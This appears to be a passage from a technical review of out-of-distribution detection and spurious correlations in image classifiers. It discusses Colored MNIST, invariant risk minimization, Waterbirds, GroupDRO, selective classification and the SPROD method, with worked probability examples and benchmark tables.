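Another reply is that researchers have been rewarding the wrong behaviour. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022; a different group from the one behind ImageNet-OOD) argue that a good classifier should cope with a changed look, so a detector should accept familiar classes in any style and flag only new classes. In one of their benchmarks, a network learns handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The test pictures of familiar classes include digits from two other sources, one of them photographs of house numbers. The pictures of new classes include letters in the same black-and-white style as MNIST.

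In the traditional test, where only MNIST digits counted as familiar, MSP's AUROC for the letters was 88.8%. When the other digits also counted as familiar, it fell to 32.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. The team also tested a score based only on the average strength and variation of the signals in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. That score reached 99.8% for the letters on the traditional test, so a method could do well on that test using style alone. Yang and colleagues' comparison of sketches with new objects shows the same pattern with larger pictures and far more classes, though the drop is smaller.

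Yang, Zhou and Liu then tried to subtract the style. Their score, SEM, is

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n),$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the picture's final features are in training and $p(x_n)$ is how common its style is. If content and style are independent, the style cancels and only the content remains. On the letters, SEM reached 96.7%. It also did well on a medical benchmark, in which the network learns to recognize COVID-19 from one source of chest X-rays and the familiar test pictures include X-rays from elsewhere. SEM separated these from CT scans with an AUROC of 99.5%, against 11.3% for MSP. But on the same benchmark it reached only 52.5% for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which no chest X-ray system should accept.

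SEM did poorly in the cross-evaluation by Wang and colleagues. They trained networks on a few CIFAR-10 classes and used other, similar pictures as new classes. MSP reached at least 90% on three such tests, while SEM scored between 40% and 44%, worse than guessing. The assumption that content and style are independent may partly explain this. When Long and colleagues sorted ImageNet-21K, they found few pictures with very new content and a very ordinary style, or the reverse. If new content usually comes with a new style, subtracting the style removes some of the evidence that the content is new.

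A more modest aim is to report both kinds of change and let the user decide which matters. Jaziri and colleagues showed that a single score is poorly suited to this. Long and colleagues measure distance in content and style separately, so a sketch of an ostrich can be near in content but far in style. However, they used these distances to sort test pictures, not to monitor a deployed system. They also assume that CLIP's training data covered everything in the benchmark, which lets them use CLIP to judge what is new to the narrower classifier. For things outside CLIP's training data, the distances could fail just as other features can.

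Even with two distances, deciding whether to flag the cat would require choosing how much new content makes a new class. The same cat could be worth flagging in a kennel's software and irrelevant in a car's. Li and colleagues also think that the user ultimately defines what counts as out-of-distribution, and that even the user may find it hard to specify.

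## Coloured digits: familiar inputs whose colour no longer predicts the label

A classifier can fail badly on a test set with no new classes and no unusual pictures. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example, Colored MNIST, made from the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each digit is red or green and has one of two labels, which the classifier must predict. Low digits mostly have one label and high digits the other. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. In the test set, most digits have the colour that went with the opposite label in training.

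### How the digits get their labels and colours

Each image starts with a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The team flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final one. They then coloured the digit to match the final label (red for 1, green for 0), but swapped the colour with a probability that depended on the environment, a set of data collected under the same conditions. That probability was 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. So shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

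The flipped labels make colour a more reliable cue than shape during training, so any method that only minimizes training error will tend to use colour. Without them, a network could get every training image right from the shape alone.

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the environments and minimizes the average error. Over ten runs, it produced networks that classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images correctly. Networks given the same digits in greyscale scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test.

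Guessing would give 50%, so the network can't have scored 17.1% just because it failed to recognise the test images. It still detects the colours and outputs the labels that went with them in training. This resembles goal misgeneralization more than a competence failure, but an agent that has learned its goal from such a cue can act on that goal, while a classifier only outputs labels.

### What one image shows

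Suppose that the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, so that colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and that the two labels are equally common. A rule that uses only colour then scores 85% in training and 10% in the test. Now take a red 7, whose shape and colour both point to label 1. Given the label, shape and colour vary independently, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{\text{train}}(1 \mid \text{both}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = 0.94,$$

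$$P_{\text{test}}(1 \mid \text{both}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.10}{0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90} = 0.25.$$

The same picture should get a different answer in the test. The same calculation for a green 7, whose cues conflict, completes the table.

| Shape and colour | Share of training images | Share of test images | Colour gives the right label in training | Colour gives the right label in the test |
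|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 67.5% | 30% | 94% | 25% |
| Conflict | 32.5% | 70% | 65% | 4% |

In training, the best policy is to follow colour in both rows, and shape only affects how confident the answer should be. No classifier can average more than 85% on new images like the training ones, so the network's 87.4% training accuracy suggests that it memorized some of the noise in its training set. Its test accuracy was 17.1%, compared with 10% for the colour rule. A network would score about 17% if it followed shape in a ninth of the conflicting images.

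As with the grey blob over water, the picture leaves the label uncertain, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and this isn't covariate shift.

All four combinations of digit group and colour occur in training. Even the conflicting images make up almost a third of the training set, so a detector that flagged them as unfamiliar would also raise false alarms on almost a third of ordinary inputs.

An idealized classifier that outputs exactly the training probabilities has an MSP of 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict. Conflicts are more common in the test set, so MSP separates training images from test images with an AUROC of 69%, counting ties as half. But a threshold that accepts 95% of training images must also accept those with conflicting cues, so it accepts every test image.

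The failure detection result is more misleading, because MSP ranks the classifier's correct answers above its errors with an AUROC of 75% in both training and the test. Shape still carries the same information about the label, so the ranking is no worse. But confidence no longer matches accuracy. Average confidence falls only from 85% to 74%, while accuracy falls from 85% to 10%, and three-quarters of the answers given with 94% confidence are now wrong.

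### What a batch shows

Many images together distinguish training from test data much better than a single image does. Shape and colour agree in 67.5 of every 100 training images on average, compared with 30 of every 100 test images. Both counts have a standard deviation below 5, so they almost never overlap. Counting requires no labels, only a way to read the digit and its colour.

The count has to use colour and shape together. Half of the digits are red and half are green in both training and test, so a detector that uses only colour cannot detect the change, however large the batch. Neither can one that uses only shape. This is an example of the blind spot that Jaziri and colleagues proved for single-number scores.

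*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting shift. The best results came from using a pretrained classifier to reduce each input to fewer dimensions, then applying a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. With coloured digits, this method would lose the evidence of the shift if the classifier's output reflected only colour, because the reduction would discard the digits' shape.

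General-purpose measures of the distance between two sets of images can also respond very little to the change. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tried two of them on versions of Colored MNIST with a single training environment. Reversing the colours raised the earth mover's distance only from 0.06 to 0.08, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from 0.00 to 0.01. Making the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, raised MMD to 1.00. A small distance can still be statistically significant in a large sample, but a monitor that flags only large distances would have missed the reversal.

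Reliably detecting a shift doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. If colour began to agree with the label 100% of the time, shape and colour would agree in 75% of images instead of 67.5%. A large batch would reveal the shift, yet a classifier that used only colour would now make no errors. It is worse when a harmful change can't be detected. If the meanings of the two labels were swapped, every correct answer would become wrong, but no test on unlabelled images could detect the change because the images would stay the same. The colour reversal can be detected without labels only because shape keeps its old relation to them.

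This may also limit attempts to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that make such predictions, and nearly all of them ranked results well on NICO++, a photograph collection with six kinds of background. It suggests they did so because these backgrounds mostly change $P(X)$ and not $P(Y\mid X)$. That is a conjecture, but it fits the coloured digits, where the change in $P(Y\mid X)$ is what lowers accuracy.

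### Training for relations that stay the same

Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses the difference between the training environments. A red digit has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other, so no single prediction from colour is best in both. A prediction from shape can be, because shape is right 75% of the time in each. IRM looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

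$$\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the network and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies the network's output and stays fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the loss in that environment.

If a network uses only colour and outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds, its best logit for a red digit is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in one environment and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the other. Training on the pooled data gives 1.73. Scaling this output down would reduce the loss in the 80% environment, and scaling it up would reduce the loss in the 90% environment, so both contribute a penalty. A network that uses only shape incurs no penalty because its best logit is 1.10 in both environments.

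With IRM, accuracy was 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test set, where a model that identified every digit correctly by shape would get 75%. IRM did not make the predictions fully invariant, which the team attributed to the small number of images with extreme outputs.

IRM depends on the shortcut's correlation with the label varying between training environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, points out that the data otherwise contain no evidence that the shortcut is unstable. Splitting one data set at random doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution.

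The result also took some tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), a random search over 50 trials chose the settings, including a penalty weight of about 91,000. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried the original code on another set of coloured digits and found IRM no better than ordinary training, although a greyscale network worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) ran further variants and found that IRMv1 failed most clearly in those where colour was the stable cue instead of the digit.

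A more basic objection is that the stable cue may not be the best one to use. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) examine why ordinary training often matches or beats specialized methods, and why it does better with all the available inputs than with only the causal ones. They attribute both results to hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label. They prove that when this variable shifts, good generalization requires learning relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones. With the coloured digits, for example, someone who knew that the colours had been reversed could read each colour the opposite way and score 90% in the test, well above the 75% that shape allows. But a classifier would need evidence of which environment it was in, and a single image provides little.

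### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues generalized the contrast between blue digits and reversed colours. They consider features $z$ that do not cause the label, such as colour or background. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the feature values that occur in only one of them, and let $\mathcal{T}$ contain those that occur in both. Diversity shift measures how much of the data lies outside the shared range:

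$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz.$$

Correlation shift measures how far the relation between feature and label changes inside it:

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

The square root reduces the weight of features that are rare in either set. Both measures run from 0 to 1. For the pooled digits, red and green each have probability 0.5 in both the training and test sets, so diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.75 between the two sets, which adds up to 1.5 over the two labels. Correlation shift is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5) = 0.75$.

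For real photographs, nobody has a list of the features that do not cause the label, so the team trained a network to tell from an image and its label which environment they came from, then estimated both shifts from that network's features. This requires labelled test data, so the method can be used to study data sets but not to monitor unlabelled inputs. The definitions also assume that each label is as common in the test data as in training, which excludes new classes, including those that appear with a familiar spurious feature.

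Colored MNIST had an estimated diversity shift of 0.00 and an estimated correlation shift of 0.55. PACS, which tests a classifier on a style absent from training, such as sketches after training on photographs, art and cartoons, had 0.81 and 0.00. Some of the other estimates are harder to trust. A set of tissue images from different hospitals had a diversity shift of 1.07, above the theoretical maximum, with an error of 0.80. ImageNet-R had a diversity shift of only 0.06, less than its correlation shift of 0.21, even though its renditions look very different from ordinary photographs.

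The team then compared ERM with 15 methods designed for shifted data, on four data sets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each data set on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's error bar, and lost a point for each on which it trailed ERM by more than that.

| Method | Score on diversity shift | Score on correlation shift | Test accuracy on Colored MNIST |
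|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9% |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 30.5% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% |

RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most, and SagNet reduces its reliance on style. MMD uses the maximum mean discrepancy to make features similar across environments. VREx evens out the loss across environments, and GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst group. No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift.

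The reversal in the table is weaker than it looks. On PACS, the reported error on ERM's score was 0.0, so SagNet gained a point for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. The positive scores for VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST. RSC, one of the leaders on diversity shift, was the only method to gain a point on the other two data sets with correlation shift, both made of real photographs. The team also chose settings for Colored MNIST using validation images from the test distribution, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have. That may be why ERM scored 29.9% here and 17.1% in the original experiment. The results still support the team's more cautious conclusion that these methods remain vulnerable to spurious correlations.

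Pretraining may matter more than the choice among these methods. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) adapted a large vision-language model and reported gains of more than 20% over the *OoD-Bench* methods on NICO, whose photographs of animals and vehicles have misleading backgrounds. The comparison is unequal because Ye and colleagues deliberately trained their NICO networks without pretraining, as the photographs overlap with ImageNet's classes. Pretraining also didn't guarantee good results. When such a model was adapted in another way, its test accuracy on a second data set with a strong spurious correlation fell steadily during training.

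Researchers still use the distinction, but mostly to study its easier half. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) takes it from OoDBench+, the benchmark's successor, and applies it to tables of numbers. The team cut connected regions out of 40 data sets, trained models on the rest and tested them inside the gaps. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. On 12 of the 40 data sets, both models still predicted fairly well inside the gap, even though the team had searched for gaps that were hard to fill. Inputs from outside the training range therefore don't always cause failure. The team left correlation shift for future work, because separating spurious relations from genuine ones would take careful experimental design and intensive tuning.

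## Birds and backgrounds: how a spurious feature hides a new class

Every digit in Colored MNIST belonged to one of the classifier's training classes. A misleading cue can also appear with an object from a new class, as in the photograph of the boat on the lake. A classifier that relies on water may label the boat "waterbird" with high confidence, and a detector based on that confidence will accept the photograph as familiar. The same classifier may be less confident about the duck on the forest path, even though its training set has many ducks.

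### Pasting birds onto backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to control which birds appear against which backgrounds. They used a collection of photographs that includes an outline of every bird, cut each bird out, and pasted it onto a background of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

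Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These are about 5% of the waterbirds, so the set must have roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds. A land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background, because fewer than 2% of the training images with a land background show a waterbird, while about 15% of those with a water background show a landbird.

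The team trained a ResNet-50 on these images until it labelled all of them correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%. The average was high because the team weighted each combination by its share of the training set, so the rare combinations had little effect on it. The network had labelled even the rare training images correctly, so it had probably memorized many of them instead of learning to ignore the background.

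### New objects on familiar backgrounds

The boat on the lake and the cat in the living room come from Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their model, an image $x$ combines two sets of features,

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e).$$

The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$, such as a bird's beak and claws, make the label correct. The environmental features $z_e$, such as water, only accompany the label. The function $\tau$ turns both into pixels. A photograph of a new class always lacks the invariant features of the known classes, but it may have a familiar background. Ming and colleagues call the boat on the lake "spurious OOD" because its background is familiar, and the cat in the living room "non-spurious OOD" because its background is new.

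In the Waterbirds experiment, they used water and land scenes without birds as the new inputs with familiar backgrounds. The unrelated images were house numbers from SVHN and scenes from LSUN and iSUN. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations $r$, which is both the share of waterbirds on water and the share of landbirds on land. At $r = 0.5$, the background carries no information about the type of bird. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score in per cent, averaged over four runs.

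| Correlation $r$ | Familiar backgrounds without birds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9 | 19.2 |
| 0.7 | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| 0.9 | 74.4 | 51.3 |

Detection gets worse as the correlation rises, but the correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the detector accepts about 60% of the empty scenes even with no correlation. The further rise of 14.5 points is uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs was 12 to 13 points, and almost none of the rise came after $r = 0.7$. The increase is larger and steadier for unrelated images, which contain neither birds nor the training backgrounds. A network that can rely on the background may learn less about birds and so have fewer features for telling a bird from anything else.

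The scenes with no bird give more direct evidence that the networks used the background. The networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". A classifier that ignored the background should label both kinds of scene similarly.

A second experiment shows the effect of the correlation more clearly. Ming and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 on backgrounds of four colours, then tested the detector with other digits on the same colours. FPR95 rose from 5.4% when colour was unrelated to the digit to 30.5% at the strongest correlation, with two of the colours mostly behind the zeros and the other two mostly behind the ones. This test is also closer to the boat on the lake, since each new image contains a new object and not just an empty background.

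A third experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks learned to tell grey hair from other hair, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. The new inputs were bald men, who have no hair colour to recognize. Energy had an FPR95 of 71.3% on them, compared with 13.9% on unrelated images, and the networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. Here, reducing the correlation from about 0.8 to 0.7 lowered FPR95 only slightly, to 70.2%.

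### Five scores on the same networks

The energy score uses only the network's outputs, which may lose evidence of novelty that the features contain. Ming and colleagues therefore compared energy with four other scores. ODIN is a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing the softmax. Gram matrices record which features tend to be active together in each layer, and the score based on them measures how far an input departs from the training data's patterns. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with $r = 0.7$ for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

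| Score | Waterbirds: familiar backgrounds | Waterbirds: unrelated images | CelebA: bald men | CelebA: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 22.6 |
| ODIN | 77.3 | 34.1 | 81.1 | 11.5 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 2.3 |
| Gram matrices | 58.3 | 0.7 | 81.2 | 3.1 |

The two feature-based scores, Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices, detect nearly all of the unrelated images but miss most of the familiar backgrounds and most of the bald men. A house number differs from a bird photograph in almost every feature, whereas an empty lake has the same water as many training images, and a bald man differs from many of them only in the hair. Mahalanobis distance misses fewer than 1% of the unrelated images but 69% of the empty lakes and forests, so an engineer who tested it only on unrelated images would overestimate how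 well it detects new inputs.

On the coloured digits, the feature-based scores helped much more. At the strongest correlation, MSP missed 43.0% of the new digits, Mahalanobis distance 15.0% and Gram matrices 4.3%. So feature-based scores can sometimes detect a new class against a familiar background. But small digits on plain colours are much simpler than photographs, and the ranking of scores changes between datasets. Gram matrices did best on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the energy score did best and Gram matrices were barely better than MSP.

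### How a background produces 99% confidence

Ming and colleagues also prove that a new object can receive any level of confidence from its background alone, even if the classifier works equally well in every training environment. They assume two equally or unequally common classes, $y = 1$ (say, waterbird) and $y = -1$ (landbird), where $\eta$ is the probability of the first. Both sets of features follow normal distributions whose means depend on the class:

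$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The bird's features have the same means and variances in every environment, but the background's differ from one environment to another.

The first step is to turn features into evidence. For a single feature $z$ with mean $\mu$ in one class, $-\mu$ in the other and variance $\sigma^2$ in both, Bayes' rule gives

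$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z)}{P(y=-1\mid z)} = \frac{2\mu z}{\sigma^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Independent features each add a term of this form, so evidence from the bird and evidence from the background add up.

The second step is to find a combination of background features that is equally informative everywhere. Suppose the background has two measurements, waves and reeds, each with variance 1. In one environment, the average for waves is $\sqrt{2}$ with waterbirds and $-\sqrt{2}$ with landbirds, and reeds are uninformative. In the other, reeds have those averages and waves are uninformative. Neither measurement works in both environments. But their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has an average of 1 with waterbirds and −1 with landbirds in both, and its variance is 1 in both. In general, the proof looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 and a positive number $\beta$ such that

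$$\frac{p^{\top}\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{in every environment } e.$$

A solution always exists if there are no more environments than background features and the environments' means are linearly independent. The best weight for the combined signal $p^{\top}z_e$ is then $2\beta$ in every environment. The signal therefore meets IRM's condition, just as the bird does, and using it lowers the training loss. If the background signal is more reliable than the bird and the classes are not too unbalanced, a classifier that ignores the bird has a lower loss than one that uses only the bird.

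In the third step, a new object replaces the bird. Its features $z_{\text{out}}$ are at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so they favour neither class and their term is zero. Only the background is left:

$$P(y=1\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-2\beta\, p^{\top}z_e - \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}.$$

Setting this equal to a chosen confidence $c$ and solving for the signal gives

$$p^{\top}z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}.$$

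In the example with waves and reeds, $\beta = 1$, so 99% confidence requires a signal of $\tfrac12 \ln 99$, or about 2.30, when the classes are equally common. That is only 1.3 standard deviations above the waterbird average, and about one waterbird photograph in ten has a background at least that strong. A typical water background, with a signal of 1, gives 88% confidence even with no bird present.

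The theorem proves only that such inputs exist. The number a detector accepts depends on how confident the classifier is about familiar photographs. Suppose the bird gives a separate signal of the same strength as the background. A typical waterbird on typical water then gets 98% confidence. A waterbird on typical land gets 50%, because its two signals cancel, so MSP ranks the duck on the path as more novel than the boat on the lake. A threshold of about 62% confidence accepts 95% of familiar photographs, but it also accepts nearly nine in ten new objects on familiar backgrounds. If the classifier used only the bird, these new objects would all get exactly 50% and the detector would flag them all.

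The proof relies on assumptions that may not hold for real photographs. Real features need not follow normal distributions, and a real boat may look more like one kind of bird than the other. The shortcut may also disappear if there are more environments than background features. The proof covers confidence but not distance, so a new object with a confident label could still lie far from the training features. In experiments on Waterbirds, Mahalanobis distance often doesn't help detect such objects, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

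Ming and colleagues checked the theory by training networks with IRM and four other methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on environment-specific features. On the empty Waterbirds scenes, these methods had an FPR95 between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. On the bald men, they ranged from 68.8% to 72.4%, compared with 71.3%. The differences are small next to the variation between runs. GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, did best on both.

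The test may understate how well GroupDRO can work. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed this version of the method, found that it works much better when the network is kept from fitting its training set perfectly. For Waterbirds, they either penalized large weights with a strength of 1.0 or stopped training after one pass through the data. Ming and colleagues tried penalties only up to 0.05 and trained for 30 passes, so their GroupDRO networks may still have relied heavily on the background.

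### Known birds on the wrong background

With those precautions, GroupDRO helps a great deal on known birds. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, its accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background was 76.9% with the usual settings, 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. The same precautions made ordinary training much worse, at 21.3% and 6.7%. When a network can't fit every training image, ordinary training gives up the rare ones, since they contribute little to the average loss. GroupDRO can't neglect them because it minimizes

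$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $g$ runs over the combinations of label and background, $P_g$ is the data in one combination and $\ell$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$.

The same problem occurs with sound. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn each new class of sound from one or five labelled examples. Accuracy fell when the background noise in test clips tended to match the noise in another class's examples, and it fell further when the benchmark made such matches as common as possible.

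One safeguard is to let a classifier abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other datasets with spurious correlations. As the classifier abstained more often, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst-performing group did not always rise. On CelebA it fell, so the classifier's more confident answers in that group were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds it rose slightly and then fell. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier abstained on half of all cases, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened.

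To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a margin for each answer. Its size is the classifier's confidence, measured as $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an answer with probability $p$, and its sign is positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. The classifier abstains when the margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of cases with a margin below $m$, the accuracy on the rest is

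$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins of one group follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 69% of that group. With $\tau = 1$ it abstains on about 62% of the cases and is right on 82% of the rest. A second group has a mean of −0.5. Abstention is just as common there, but accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because abstaining removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of symmetric distributions, abstaining more often steadily raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%.

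This fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy started below 50%, but not Waterbirds, where it started above 50%. The team left open the Waterbirds case, where the margins are not symmetric and the result for skewed distributions doesn't apply either.

Even when abstaining helps every group, it can help some much more than others. The team compared the answers the classifier gave after abstaining with a reference set, which had the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but was drawn at random from all the classifier's answers, without regard to group. The classifier did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. The difference matters most in a chest X-ray dataset, where the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the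 ones nobody has diagnosed or treated. On that group, the classifier did worse than the reference at every threshold.

So a hospital that checked only average accuracy would conclude that abstention works well. As with the coloured digits, a confidence score can rank answers well over a whole dataset while confident errors are concentrated in one part of it.

GroupDRO largely fixed this. Accuracy in the worst group consistently improved as networks trained with it abstained more often, although small gaps to the reference remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. GroupDRO requires a group label for each training image, so someone has to suspect the right cue before training, but the grouping can be imperfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%,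 compared with 86.7% using the true groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### SPROD: several centres for each class

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPROD, a method meant to improve detection without knowing the spurious cue. It uses the features of an already trained network and needs only the class labels of the training images.

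SPROD first scales every feature vector to length 1 and averages the vectors in each class to get a prototype. In Waterbirds, the waterbird prototype lies towards water because most waterbirds are on water. In the second stage, SPROD labels each training image by its nearest prototype. Some waterbirds on land will be closer to the landbird prototype, so it separates these errors from the rest of the class and gives each group its own prototype. In the third stage, it reassigns every waterbird to the nearer of the two waterbird prototypes and computes both again. It does the same for landbirds. The score of a new image is its distance to the nearest of all these prototypes. Waterbirds on land now have a prototype close to them, so a threshold loose enough to accept them need not also accept empty lakes.

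The team compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five datasets, using a ResNet-50 without further training. UrbanCars has urban and country cars, each with a misleading background and a misleading object beside it. Animals MetaCoCo has photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight types of setting, and each test holds out two kinds as new. Spurious ImageNet has pictures of misleading cues alone, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

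| Dataset | New inputs | MSP | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water and land scenes without birds | 87.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | Bald men | 98.7 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| UrbanCars | Background and object without the car | 97.3 | 42.5 | 19.0 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | Two held-out animals | 83.8 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| Spurious ImageNet | Misleading cues without the class | 74.1 | 70.4 | 58.0 |

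On average, SPROD missed 49.1% of the new inputs and KNN, the second-best method, missed 58.4%. Most of SPROD's advantage comes from UrbanCars, Spurious ImageNet and Animals MetaCoCo. On Waterbirds, KNN was almost as good, although it only measures the distance to the nearest training images and doesn't correct for backgrounds. So SPROD's refinement can't be why the empty scenes in Waterbirds are easy to detect.

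The network's features probably matter more. Zohrabi and colleagues found that training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. Ming and colleagues had trained their networks on Waterbirds, which may partly explain why their feature-based scores missed so many empty scenes. A general-purpose network has features for many kinds of objects, and some of them can show that a bird is missing. Training it only to separate two kinds of bird may not preserve those features because the task can be done without them, just as Li and colleagues' network could classify airplanes, cats and trucks without features that separate cats from dogs.

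Applying a softmax to SPROD's distances made detection much worse, particularly on the datasets with two classes. As with logits, the softmax depends only on the differences between the distances, so an image far from every prototype can still get a high score if it is a little closer to one than to the others.

The new inputs in Waterbirds are empty scenes, so SPROD's near-perfect result there doesn't show that it would detect the boat on the lake. Animals MetaCoCo is a better test, since its new inputs are real animals in settings that the known animals share. SPROD accepted 70.1% of them as familiar, and its lead over KNN was smaller than the roughly 12-point variation between runs. On Spurious ImageNet, three other scores had a lower FPR95 than SPROD, the lowest being 52.6%.

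On CelebA, SPROD had the best AUROC of the 12 methods, but it was only 61.6%, and SPROD accepted 93.7% of the bald men. The team notes that CelebA has many wrong labels. The features may also contribute, because a network trained on general photographs may not represent hair in enough detail to show that it is missing.

SPROD also depends on training images that break the usual pairing of bird and background. It finds the waterbirds on land because some of them are closer to the landbird prototype than to the waterbird prototype. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, SPROD would have no such group to separate, and the waterbird prototype would still reflect the water background.

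## Predicting a classifier's errors across several kinds of shift

In the experiments on birds and bald men, a detector counted as successful if it flagged inputs from outside the training classes, whatever the classifier answered. An engineer who adds a detector to a medical or driving system usually wants to stop wrong answers before anyone acts on them. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 therefore argue that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch.

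### Judging a detector by the classifier's errors

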